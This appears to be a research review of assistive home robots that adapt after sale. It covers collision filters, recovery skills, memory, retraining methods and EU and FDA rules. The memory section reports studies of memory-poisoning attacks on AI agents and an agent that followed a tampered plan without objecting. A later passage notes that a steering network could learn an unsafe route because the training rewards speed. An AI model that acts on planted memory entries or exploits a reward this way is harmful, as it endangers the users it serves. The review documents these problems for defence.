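In a larger, simulated test, the planner had to choose which of four places in a home to go to for an object. With a memory of where things were, it chose correctly for all 88 named objects, compared with 77 without it, and its median decision time fell from 28.6 to 7.0 seconds. The researchers then moved the objects. The planner fully corrected its record, adding the new place and removing the old one, in 76 of 88 cases, but it went to the right place on the next request in 83. In at least seven cases, then, the robot went to the right place while its record was still partly wrong, and a user who judged the memory by the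 robot's behaviour would have missed those errors.

### Stopping before contact

The filter works on short batches of motion:

1. A camera that measures depth gives the position of every visible surface. The software removes the robot itself, the object to be picked up, the surface under it and the destination, because the robot has to touch these. Everything else counts as an obstacle, even if the software can't identify it.
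2. The VLA proposes its next motions. The software predicts where the gripper and anything it holds will be after each of the next five, which together last a quarter of a second.
3. It calculates the smallest distance to an obstacle after each motion and releases only the motions before the first one that would bring the distance down to 6.67 cm or less.
4. If the very first motion would do so, the robot makes none of them. It moves briefly upwards and away from the obstacle, then looks again.

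The minimum distance is 6.67 cm, which is a margin of 1.51 cm plus the furthest the gripper can travel in five steps. If the predicted distances are 11, 9, 7.5, 6.4 and 5.1 cm, the robot makes the first three motions and discards the other two because their distances are below the minimum.

Adding up the VLA's commands would give the wrong positions, because a real arm lags behind its commands. The software therefore models the gripper as if a spring were pulling it to the commanded position:

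p̈ = ω²(p_goal − p) − 2ωṗ

Here p is the gripper's position, ṗ is its speed, p̈ is its acceleration, and ω, about 12 per second, sets how quickly the arm responds. This equation is the spring from Wong and colleagues' feeding motion, without the learned push.

The prediction covers only the gripper and its load, so the robot's elbow could still hit something. It also treats obstacles as if they stay where the camera last detected them. Processing the camera data takes about 171 milliseconds on average, the VLA takes 48 and the filter takes 21. If these run one after another, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 12 cm, nearly twice the minimum distance, before the robot reacts.

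Feeding would need a different check, because a minimum distance of 6.67 cm would prevent the fork from reaching CR2's mouth. If the software treated the mouth as the destination, it would no longer check the distance to the place where CR2 most needs protection. Near the face, the robot would have to rely on limits on force and speed.

A filter can also bend the path instead of cutting it short. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, describe one that looks for the smoothest motions close to the VLA's proposal that satisfy

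h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h − ξ

where h is the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond the required minimum, and γ is the largest share of it that the robot may use up in one step. With γ = 0.2 and 10 cm to spare, the robot must still have 8 cm after one step and 6.4 cm after two, so it slows down as it gets closer. In a demonstration on a real arm, the robot carried a bowl around a bottle that it had knocked over without the filter. But the software can make ξ larger than zero, at a penalty, when it finds no better solution, so the limit is not absolute. CarryOn's filter is cruder, but it never knowingly releases a motion that breaks the limit.

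### Less contact, but few finished tasks

CarryOn's researchers tested their filter on 900 simulated episodes from Cui and colleagues' benchmark. In half of them, objects on a table were in the robot's way, and in the other half a human hand holding something was. Touching a protected object is one kind of violation, and gripping something too hard is another. The base policy was π0.5, either in its original form or after retraining on 19,664 demonstrations without collisions. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%:

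| Policy | Violation | Success without violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Original with filter | 22.7% | 14.6% | 62.7% |
| Retrained | 52.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Retrained with filter | 6.1% | 25.6% | 68.3% |

The filter prevented far more contact than retraining did, but retraining improved task performance more. Adding the filter to the retrained policy removed most of the remaining violations and left the success rate almost unchanged. Most episodes that would have ended in a collision instead ended with the task unfinished. That is better for someone sitting next to the robot, though a robot that completes a quarter of its tasks is not much help.

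Manufacturers can have both by retraining the policy on safe demonstrations before they freeze it, as with RICL's network.

The filter's results also depend on the policy it is used with. In scenes with unfamiliar hands and grips, violations occurred in 38.7% of episodes when the filter was used with the original policy and in 3.3% when it was used with the retrained policy. Like RICL's blending rule, the filter therefore needs to be tested again with each new VLA.

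Comparisons within the table are more trustworthy than any single number in it. Cui and colleagues report that their retrained π0.5 succeeded in 51% to 63% of episodes on these kinds of task, about twice the rate CarryOn reports. With unfamiliar hands, they counted collisions in 10.0% of episodes, while CarryOn reports violations in 80.7%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two teams probably ran or scored the test differently.

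On the real arm, the researchers tested a policy trained only to move a carrot with nothing in the way, and placed an obstacle in the arm's path. The arm completed the task without contact in all 20 trials with the filter, compared with 0 of 20 when the filter was off. Twenty clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

### Picking the carrot up again

A filter can't retrieve a dropped object, so when the judge reports a failure, the system suspends the VLA and runs a recovery skill made of conventional control steps. The robot looks for the object, grasps it, lifts it and uses the gripper's width to check whether it is holding anything. It then carries the object close to the destination, checks again and returns control to the VLA.

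Between rounds of testing, an AI model studies some of the failures and can propose a new grasp height or switch on a prepared extra step, such as comparing the object with a reference picture. Code rejects proposals that are out of range or in the wrong format. With a bottle of barbecue sauce, for example, the skill first aimed for a height of 66 mm, and three of 20 attempts succeeded. In the failures that the model studied, the gripper always jammed at about 110 mm, so the model raised the target to 110 mm. The gripper then reached it, but the bottle often slipped, and three of the 17 failed cases succeeded. The model lowered the target to 105 mm, and 11 of the remaining 14 succeeded.

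This resembles FEAST's method of changing a setting within a fixed range, and it has the same weakness, since a permitted height can still be a bad one. It is also easy to undo because the system saves each version of the skill.

The paper's headline result is that recovery rose from 13% to 80%. The researchers disturbed 200 simulated episodes by moving the object 12 cm after the robot had lifted it. The VLA alone completed 26 of them, and the robot completed 58 with the original recovery skill. The researchers then revised the skill and reran only the 142 failures, of which 83 succeeded. After another revision, 19 of the remaining 59 succeeded, which brought the total to 160. The 80% is therefore the share of episodes that succeeded at least once in up to three tries.

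Repetition alone could have achieved much of this. If each try with the original skill had an independent 29% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within three tries would be 1 − 0.71³ = 64%. The revisions probably helped too, because 58% of the failed episodes succeeded on the next try, even though these were presumably the harder ones. But the model based its revisions on failures from the same set of episodes. The result doesn't show how often the final skill would succeed on a first try, or with objects it wasn't adjusted for.

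The same problem affects the test on the real arm. The robot completed 9 of 20 tasks with the original skill and one attempt, and 18 of 20 with a grasp 2 cm lower and up to three attempts. Three independent attempts at the original 45% success rate would complete 83% of tasks without lowering the grasp.

For many chores, a user won't mind if the robot needs three attempts, but each attempt is another movement near the user. In the paper's procedure, the filter checks only the VLA's motions, and the recovery skills appear to move the arm without this check. If recovery fails, the robot moves back and opens its gripper. This is harmless with a carrot, but if the robot were holding a cup of tea and wrongly detected a lost grip, it would drop the tea.

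*ForkCast* (2026) studies whether a robot can intervene earlier. After each batch of motions, its software decides whether to let a frozen VLA continue or use one of a few prepared repairs, such as changing the camera view. Neither approach gives the VLA new abilities. CarryOn's VLA was trained on lifting lids and picking up food before it was frozen, and no recovery skill would enable it to peel the carrot.

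### Who may write to the memory

A wrong entry in a user's profile can do more harm than a misunderstood request, because the robot may use it again every day. In CarryOn, the planner can add to the profile during a conversation, and another AI model reviews the conversation afterwards and adds lasting facts that the planner missed. It is supposed to store "always cook 2 eggs from now on" and ignore "I don't want meat today". Speakers tell the robot who they are, and it assumes the same person is speaking until someone else gives a name. If a visitor doesn't give one, the robot may store the visitor's tastes in the user's profile.

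Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how such errors spread in software that doesn't control a robot. One program answered questions about hospital records after looking up similar questions in its memory, and it tended to copy what it found, including mistakes. With a fixed set of correct examples, it answered 16.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it also saved every answer it gave, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only correct answers.

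Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found signs that a program can relearn a wrong rule after it is deleted, using records of what the program did while following the rule. Suppose a robot wrongly notes that someone dislikes tea and stops offering it for a month. If the user deletes the note, the robot still has a month of records without tea and could draw the same conclusion from them. In simulated household tasks, one LLM succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its inferred rules after each task and 26.7% when it kept them. For a more capable model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

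A home robot has to remember a user's diet between meals, but it can keep the user's exact words next to any rule it derives from them, so that a person can check the rule. *HiMe* (2026) instructs a robot's AI model to store only facts that come from explicit user instructions or direct visual evidence, and to mark old facts as past when something changes. CarryOn instead replaces the old entry, which loses the kind of history that Wang and Srivastava found useful when a routine returned. *LogLook* (2026) warns that facts can also disappear when a model keeps rewriting a single note.

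The robot also needs evidence of whether its own actions worked. *AGM* records a grasp as successful only if the camera shows the object rising with the gripper. With this check and the task divided into steps, a frozen π0.5 picked up objects the requested number of times in all simulated trials, compared with 42% of trials for π0.5 alone.

People and cameras are good sources for different facts, so *AVALON* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets them change different parts of a four-legged robot's memory. Only people can decide where the robot is allowed to go, and only evidence that the robot gathers on the spot can change its record of what is physically there. In all five trials in which a user reported a cart in a doorway, the robot went to check before it updated the entry. The software can't yet enforce detailed permissions. In the vegetarian's kitchen, the same rule would let the robot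 update its entry for the pan after seeing meat in it, but never its entry for the person's diet.

Someone could also plant a false entry in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that about half of such attempts against two software agents succeeded on average, that the effects lasted into later sessions, and that existing defences covered them incompletely. Memory poisoning is on the 2026 list of critical risks reproduced in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Agents can't be relied on to notice the tampering. In a small set of trials in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), an agent followed a plan without objecting after researchers had altered it just after it was written. The agent often noticed changes made later, when it still had a history to compare them with.

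Most of the proposed safeguards are forms of record-keeping and access control. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists what a memory system has to manage, including each entry's origin, its expiry date and the option to quarantine it. *MemOS* (2025) proposes a log of every change and permissions that depend on who is asking, for which entry and in what situation. *ECHO* (2026) adds that a deletion has to cover everything the software has derived from the entry. Software can also score how much to trust each new entry, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found the threshold hard to set, because the system rejects everything if it is too strict and misses subtle attacks if it is too loose.

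Another safeguard is to prevent stored text from directly controlling the robot's motion. The robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) uses memory to interpret requests, while separate software on the robot controls motion and runs safety checks. CarryOn has a similar separation, so a false entry can't switch off its filter. But the filter checks only distances to obstacles, so if someone removed a nut allergy from a user's profile, it wouldn't stop the robot from delivering peanuts. Changes to such entries should take effect only after the user, or a caregiver the user has chosen, has seen the old and new versions and approved the change.

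## What retraining the network gains and loses

CarryOn's arm can't peel a carrot, and adding entries to its memory wouldn't enable it to. He and Xu (2026) point out in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, that a task outside a robot's available skills requires new behaviour, however well the robot chooses among the skills it has.

The robot may also need better perception. For example, a face detector retrained on pictures of Ko in difficult light might have worked without the cap he wore to stop reflections.

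Stored demonstrations can fill some of these gaps, but RICL's network succeeded about twice as often after the researchers also retrained it on those demonstrations. Retraining on collision-free demonstrations made the VLA in CarryOn's tests safer and more successful.

### Learning from 1,200 folded shirts

Some of the best evidence for changing the weights comes from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA that improves at a task through practice:

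1. People steer the robot through the task, and engineers fine-tune the VLA on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns from the attempts to predict how much longer the task will take from any given moment.
4. Software uses these predictions to label each recorded action as good or bad.
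5. Engineers fine-tune the VLA on all the recordings, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the input always carries the "good" label.

Suppose the second network predicts that the task will take 60 more seconds, the robot acts for 2 seconds, and the prediction drops to 50. The action saved 60 − 50 − 2 = 8 seconds. If the prediction had risen to 75, the action would have lost 17 seconds. The software labels an action good if its score, the number of seconds saved, is above a threshold for that task, and it counts every human correction as good. Bad actions stay in the training data, so the network learns what both kinds look like.

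Practice more than doubled the VLA's successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with its results after step 1 alone. It also roughly halved the failure rate on these tasks. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

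One experiment is close to personalization. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. An owner could well prefer collar-up folds, and no speed or distance setting could satisfy that preference. But the experiment used a single orange shirt in a fixed starting position, and with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the 1,200 attempts could have taken up to 67 hours of robot time.

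People also had to label the attempts and reset the scene. An update doesn't always improve even the task it is meant for. In box assembly, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained weights because they found this useful for avoiding drift. This also lets engineers remove a bad batch of recordings by leaving it out and training again, although this takes far more work than deleting a line from a preference note. The researchers tested each specialized network only on its own task, so the results don't show whether the espresso network got worse at other tasks.

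### Fifty demonstrations from one place

A caregiver or technician is unlikely to record hundreds of attempts. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) took the VLA that RICL started from and fine-tuned it on only about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or 100 of putting a plate in a dish rack. They recorded each task in a single setting with small variations, such as five starting positions for the eraser.

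They then tested three things: the trained task in the same setting, that task with different objects, backgrounds or camera positions, and other tasks the original VLA could be expected to do. The last test had 44 cases with 17 different instructions.

With the usual fine-tuning methods, the robot scored 70–80% in the familiar setting but only 30–50% in new ones. This is *overfitting*, which means learning details of the examples that don't matter to the task. The robot also got worse at other tasks, which researchers call *forgetting*. In simulation, longer training made both problems worse, and eventually the robot began to fail at the new task even in the familiar setting. Training more gently preserved more of the old abilities but lowered performance in new scenes.

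Overfitting would be a serious problem for someone like Ko, who eats in bed on some days and in a wheelchair on others. Fifty demonstrations recorded from the wheelchair might improve the robot's performance there without helping at all in bed.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Yadav and colleagues' remedy, RETAIN, is to average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ̃ = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft

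Here θ_pre stands for the original weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones and θ̃ for the weights the robot will use. The number α sets how much of the change to keep. For two made-up weights, the calculation gives:

| | Original (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second weight | −1.20 | −1.10 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 |

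The software does this for every weight in the network. On the real robot, the researchers tried the three middle values of α in one new scene, then used the best one in the other new scenes. If α is too small, the robot barely learns the task.

In the new scenes, the averaged network scored over 60% with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. Yadav and colleagues summarize this as a success rate about 40% higher than the best earlier fine-tuning methods. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, but their other figures suggest a relative increase. The best earlier methods scored about 50% and RETAIN averaged about 70%, which is 20 points, or 40%, higher.

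The success scores can also overstate how often the robot finished the task, because they include partial credit. A robot scores 0.2 for picking up the eraser, 0.8 for making the wiping motion, and 1 only if it erases at least 90% of the text. A score of 80% could therefore mean that the robot wiped the board in every trial but never erased enough of the text. Each evaluation had only ten trials. If one method succeeded in eight of ten trials and another in five, the 95% confidence intervals would be 49–94% and 24–76%, so the size of RETAIN's advantage is uncertain. The advantage is more credible because it appeared on both real tasks and, to a lesser extent, in simulation.

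Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why averaging works. Averaging helped more when the original VLA had learned from more data, which suggests that it recovers general abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. It also produces networks that stopping the fine-tuning early would not, because the weights follow a curved path during training and the averages lie on a straight line between its two ends.

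### Forgetting is common but not inevitable

The averaged network did about as well as the original VLA on the 44 cases that tested other tasks. After learning the two new tasks one after the other, it also did better on the first than a network fine-tuned in sequence without averaging. Retraining therefore does not have to cause forgetting.

Engineers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, a method called *replay*. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this by teaching two VLAs a series of simulated tasks. When the VLAs trained only on the newest task, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. When they also trained on 20% of the data from each earlier task, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7.

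The networks forgot more when they had less old data. With 2%, the loss was about 10 to 20 points, and with 0.2% they forgot nearly everything. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues' robot kept moving the bowl to the cabinet, even though they had mixed in a few examples of moving it to the stove.

Some of the lost skills also came back after a little more training, so the network must have retained part of what it had learned. That makes the loss easier to repair, but until someone does so, a user who asks for a cup is no better off than if the robot had lost the skill completely.

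These remedies have drawbacks. Replay requires the old data, which the manufacturer has but a technician in someone's home may not. Averaging can limit what the robot learns. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a series of tasks by trial and error. Its average success rate rose from about 57% to 81.2% with ordinary updates, but only to 66.0% with RETAIN. Ordinary updates caused almost no forgetting in that experiment, so averaging had little to prevent.

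### Why the weights don't show what changed

A caregiver can tell roughly what the robot will do differently when a preference note changes from "medium distance" to "high distance", but not when a weight changes from 0.40 to 0.50, because the weight's effect depends on the other weights.

Imagine a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. The input is the measured distance to a cup, and the output is how far the arm moves:

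| | First weight | Second weight | Movement for a cup 10 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 10 cm |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 2 | 10 cm |
| Average of the two | 1.25 | 1.25 | 15.6 cm |

Fine-tuning changed both weights greatly but left the behaviour exactly the same. The average of the original and fine-tuned weights is closer to the original, yet it sends the arm more than 5 cm too far. Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that averaging usually works much better in real networks, but an engineer can't assume that a network halfway between two good ones is also good.

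Real networks also use many of the same weights for many tasks, so an update meant for one can affect the others. Mathematics can give a rough estimate of the damage. If an update changes one weight by Δ, the error on an old task rises by approximately

½ × F × Δ²

where F measures how sensitive that task is to the weight. With F = 100, a change of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the error. With F = 0.01, the same change adds only 0.00005.

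Hu and colleagues used this kind of sensitivity to study why large networks forget less than small ones. Learning a new task changed a large VLA in directions where the old tasks' average sensitivity was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for a small network. A large network seems able to change more without disrupting the tasks it has already learned. But the calculation needs data from the old tasks, holds only for small changes and estimates an average error, so an engineer can't use it to check whether the fork will now stop too close to CR2's face.

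Retraining can also have unintended effects far removed from the task being trained. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) took a general AI model that answers questions about pictures and trained it to control a robot. Its score on a yes-or-no test about which objects were in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary picture questions into the training data did not prevent the decline.

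This experiment turned a general model into a robot policy, a much larger change than adapting a finished policy to one home. Still, testing only the robot's movements could have missed the loss. In a system like CarryOn, where an AI model checks from pictures whether each step has worked, that model should therefore not share weights with a policy that engineers retrain.

### Small adapters

Three methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a smaller network alongside them. All three count as retraining under Huang and colleagues' rule, but engineers can switch off the smaller network and return to the base policy.

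An *adapter* adds a correction to the weights themselves. In the most common kind, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the weights of one layer become

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen table of original weights, and B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training sets only 16,000 numbers. But their product BA is a full-sized table, so those 16,000 numbers can change all million weights.

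An adapter therefore limits how complicated the change can be, but not how large it is or which tasks it affects. Hu and colleagues' simulations show how much the result depends on the training method:

| How the VLA learned a series of tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| Trial and error, with an adapter | 0.3 points |
| Trial and error, changing all the weights | 40.9 points |
| Demonstrations, with an adapter | 78.7 points |

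Hu and colleagues explain that trial and error strengthens actions the network already takes some of the time, so its behaviour shifts gradually. Demonstrations can push it towards actions it would almost never have taken. This creates a dilemma for personalization, because trial and error is gentler but less suited to teaching a completely new motion. For example, a robot that never peels an orange by chance has no success to learn from.

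The adapter results are further evidence that engineers can't judge an update by its size or complexity alone. A larger adapter's changes to the weights were about as complex as those from full retraining by a standard measure (an average effective rank of 303, compared with 325), but performance on earlier tasks fell by only 0.6 points instead of 40.9. Hu and colleagues think the difference depends on how evenly the changes are spread across the network's layers.

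In the same simulations, giving each task its own adapter caused no forgetting, and the robot learned nearly as well, with an average success rate of 79.6% compared with 81.2% for a single shared adapter. An adapter for peeling oranges can't affect feeding as long as the robot never loads it at mealtimes, but nothing limits what the robot might do while peeling.

### A correction added to each motion

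Engineers can also leave the base policy's calculations alone and adjust its output. A *correction network*, which roboticists call a residual policy, adds a small movement to each one that the base policy proposes:

final motion = base policy's motion + correction

According to *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), the correction can be learned from a person correcting the robot or by trial and error, among other methods. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), a person gently pushes the arm in the right direction while the base policy keeps running, and the correction network learns from these pushes. This method raised success rates by over 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and assembling a belt, and did better than both fine-tuning the base policy and training a new one from scratch.

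The correction network also takes in force measurements, so it can add a sense of touch, which tasks like dressing require, to a robot that works mainly by sight.

Unlike a change to the weights, a correction is a movement measured in centimetres, so software can cap it. Without a cap, the correction can override the base policy completely. Even capped corrections can add up. Suppose the base policy issues 20 small movements a second, each relative to the arm's current position, and the correction to each is capped at 1 mm. If every correction points left and the base policy doesn't compensate, the arm will be 5 cm off course after two and a half seconds. A designer who wants to keep a spoon within 2 cm of its tested path has to limit the total deviation as well as each correction.

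The correction also changes the camera images that the frozen base policy receives next. Once the arm is off its usual path, those images may not resemble any from the policy's tests, and the actions it proposes can change as a result.

### Steering the random input

Many robot policies start each motion from a list of random numbers, which the network gradually refines into a movement. Given the same camera images and the same random numbers, such a policy can produce exactly the same movement every time. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, make use of this by training a small second network to choose the numbers. If only some starting numbers lead to a good grasp, the second network learns to pick those.

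In some cases on a real robot, steering raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts. That is far fewer than the 1,200 attempts at folding a T-shirt, though the tasks are not comparable. Steering doesn't require access to the base policy's weights, so a company could steer a policy it rents from another company.

Every movement still comes from the frozen network, so steering can't add a movement the network can't produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the method works only if the base policy is "steerable".

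But the frozen network was trained to imitate its demonstrations only from random starting numbers. These normally follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them is above 6 or below −6 only about twice in a billion draws. If the second network outputs a 6, the robot may make a movement that is in none of the demonstrations and that ordinary tests would not have revealed. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) addresses this by penalizing values that stray too far from the usual distribution.

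Even if the numbers stay in their usual range, earlier tests no longer show how often the robot will fail, because they measured an average failure rate over random starts. Suppose one start in 1,000 sends the fork past the user's cheek. A test of 300 bites would miss it 74% of the time. If that route is also the fastest and the training rewards speed, the second network could learn to choose it at every bite.

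## What safety rules ask of a robot that changes after sale

A company that sells an assistive robot must show that the robot is safe before the first customer uses it, and must know which later changes require a new assessment. Under the main European and American rules, that depends largely on whether the maker planned and assessed the change in advance. The rules don't classify changes by whether they alter the network's weights, so keeping the network frozen makes approval easier only in some cases.

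### Machinery, medical device or household appliance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, so a motorized feeding arm would normally qualify. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A washing machine is clearly excluded, but an arm that fetches cups at home is harder to classify because the Regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

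The Machinery Regulation also doesn't apply where more specific EU laws cover the same risks. For a feeding arm, the most likely such law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices. It classifies a product by the purpose its maker states, and compensating for a disability is one of the medical purposes. An arm is therefore probably a medical device if it is sold to feed people who can't feed themselves, but probably not if it is sold to fetch drinks for anyone who wants one.

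The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, if an outside body must assess those products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date.

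Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act for now. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a page by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a Commission proposal to move them as well. A feeding arm in the lowest-risk class of medical device, which makers can usually assess themselves, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Makers can generally sell simple eating aids for patients without FDA review, but a robot that works in a fundamentally new way can lose that exemption.

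FEAST's designers based their safety assessment on ISO 13482, a voluntary standard. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, in particular mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes medical devices, so a company that sold FEAST's arm as one couldn't rely on the standard in the same way. ISO has since been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly, so a maker should state which edition it followed. The standard treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard, but it is not a procedure for approving later changes.

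A robot that follows a standard is legally presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation only if the EU has published a reference to that standard for this purpose. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) still described the Commission's first decision on such standards as upcoming.

### When a frozen network may count as self-evolving

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body is an independent organization with official authority to assess products. A safety function prevents or reduces a risk, for example by stopping the arm when the fork meets too much force. The requirement does not cover the rest of the machine.

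This rule doesn't apply to ordinary code that compares the measured force with a limit of 1 newton. It may apply to a neural network that stops the arm when it detects a face outside the expected zone.

The uncertainty arises because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, exclude software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network can't learn after sale, but its responses came from training rather than explicit programming. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that training before sale already counts as evolution, so most machine-learning components would probably need the stricter treatment. Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Control systems in the new regulation*, list machine learning as one of two properties that require a notified body, which suggests that machine learning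 alone might not be enough.

Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. By November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had released four chapters of its own guide to the regulation, but the editors had not fully approved the draft on AI. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding even when it is finished.

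### Rules on settings, stored data and later modifications

Other parts of the Machinery Regulation apply whether or not a robot learns, and they cover much more than network weights. The maker has to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator or the machine itself makes them. This requirement seems to apply to preference rules written by an LLM.

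The robot also has to record changes to its software and configuration. The maker has to identify data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect it against accidental or deliberate corruption. For a robot that serves food, this could include a list of the user's allergies. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives want to delay the requirements on corruption and on logs of safety software until December 2027. The EU's consolidated text of May 2026 sets no separate date for these requirements.

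Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must be kept for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it will do and why in a way its operator can understand. A message on a screen might not meet this requirement for CR2, because the mouth wiper sometimes blocked the view of the screen.

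A change after sale is a *substantial modification* only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new assessment. Non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt.

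The third condition makes this definition narrow for a robot controlled by software. During FEAST's home trial, a researcher reduced the minimum distance to the face from 7 to 6 cm. If a technician did the same to a robot on the market, the risk might rise slightly, but the change wouldn't be a substantial modification unless it required new protection. The robot would still have to meet the safety requirements, and a maker with reason to believe that its product doesn't meet them has to correct, withdraw or recall it.

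### Getting future changes approved in advance

The AI Act has a broader test. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if any other change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance. Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale if the provider determined those changes in advance, described them in the technical documentation and had them assessed with the original system.

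This exception may not help the maker of a feeding arm sold as machinery. The July 2026 amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation, and Article 43 isn't among them. The maker would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of "substantial modification", which also excludes planned changes but doesn't describe how to get them approved.

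The FDA has a more detailed procedure, called a *predetermined change control plan*. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers AI-enabled devices that go through one of three kinds of review. In a 510(k), the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk. The maker of an eating aid that is exempt from review therefore has no application to attach a plan to.

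Suppose a feeding robot does need review, and its maker expects to retrain the food detector because it misses food in dim rooms. The plan has three parts:

1. **The planned changes.** The maker describes what will change and what won't. Here, the detector will get new weights after training on pictures from dim rooms, but the camera, the fork motions and the intended users will stay the same.
2. **The method.** The maker explains how it will develop, test and release each update. It might require the new detector to find food in at least 950 of 1,000 new pictures from dim rooms, and to do no worse than the old one in good light. If a version fails, the robots keep the old weights.
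3. **The assessment of effects.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the tests control the risks. A detector that finds more food in the dark might also mistake a folded napkin for food, so the test pictures need to include napkins.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without submitting each one for review. Retraining the same detector to guide the fork into the mouth would be outside this plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

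A detector that finds only 94% of the food has about a 10% chance of passing the 950-picture test by luck. If the maker may try 20 such versions, and their results are independent, there is an almost 90% chance that at least one will pass. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts, or require any version that passes to pass again on new pictures.

### Four changes to one feeding arm

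Suppose a company puts a feeding arm on the EU market as machinery in February 2027. The arm has a frozen VLA, an object memory and a store of demonstrations. The company has tested fork speeds of 0.05 to 0.2 metres per second near the face, and ordinary code limits the arm's force, speed and working space. This example is not legal advice.

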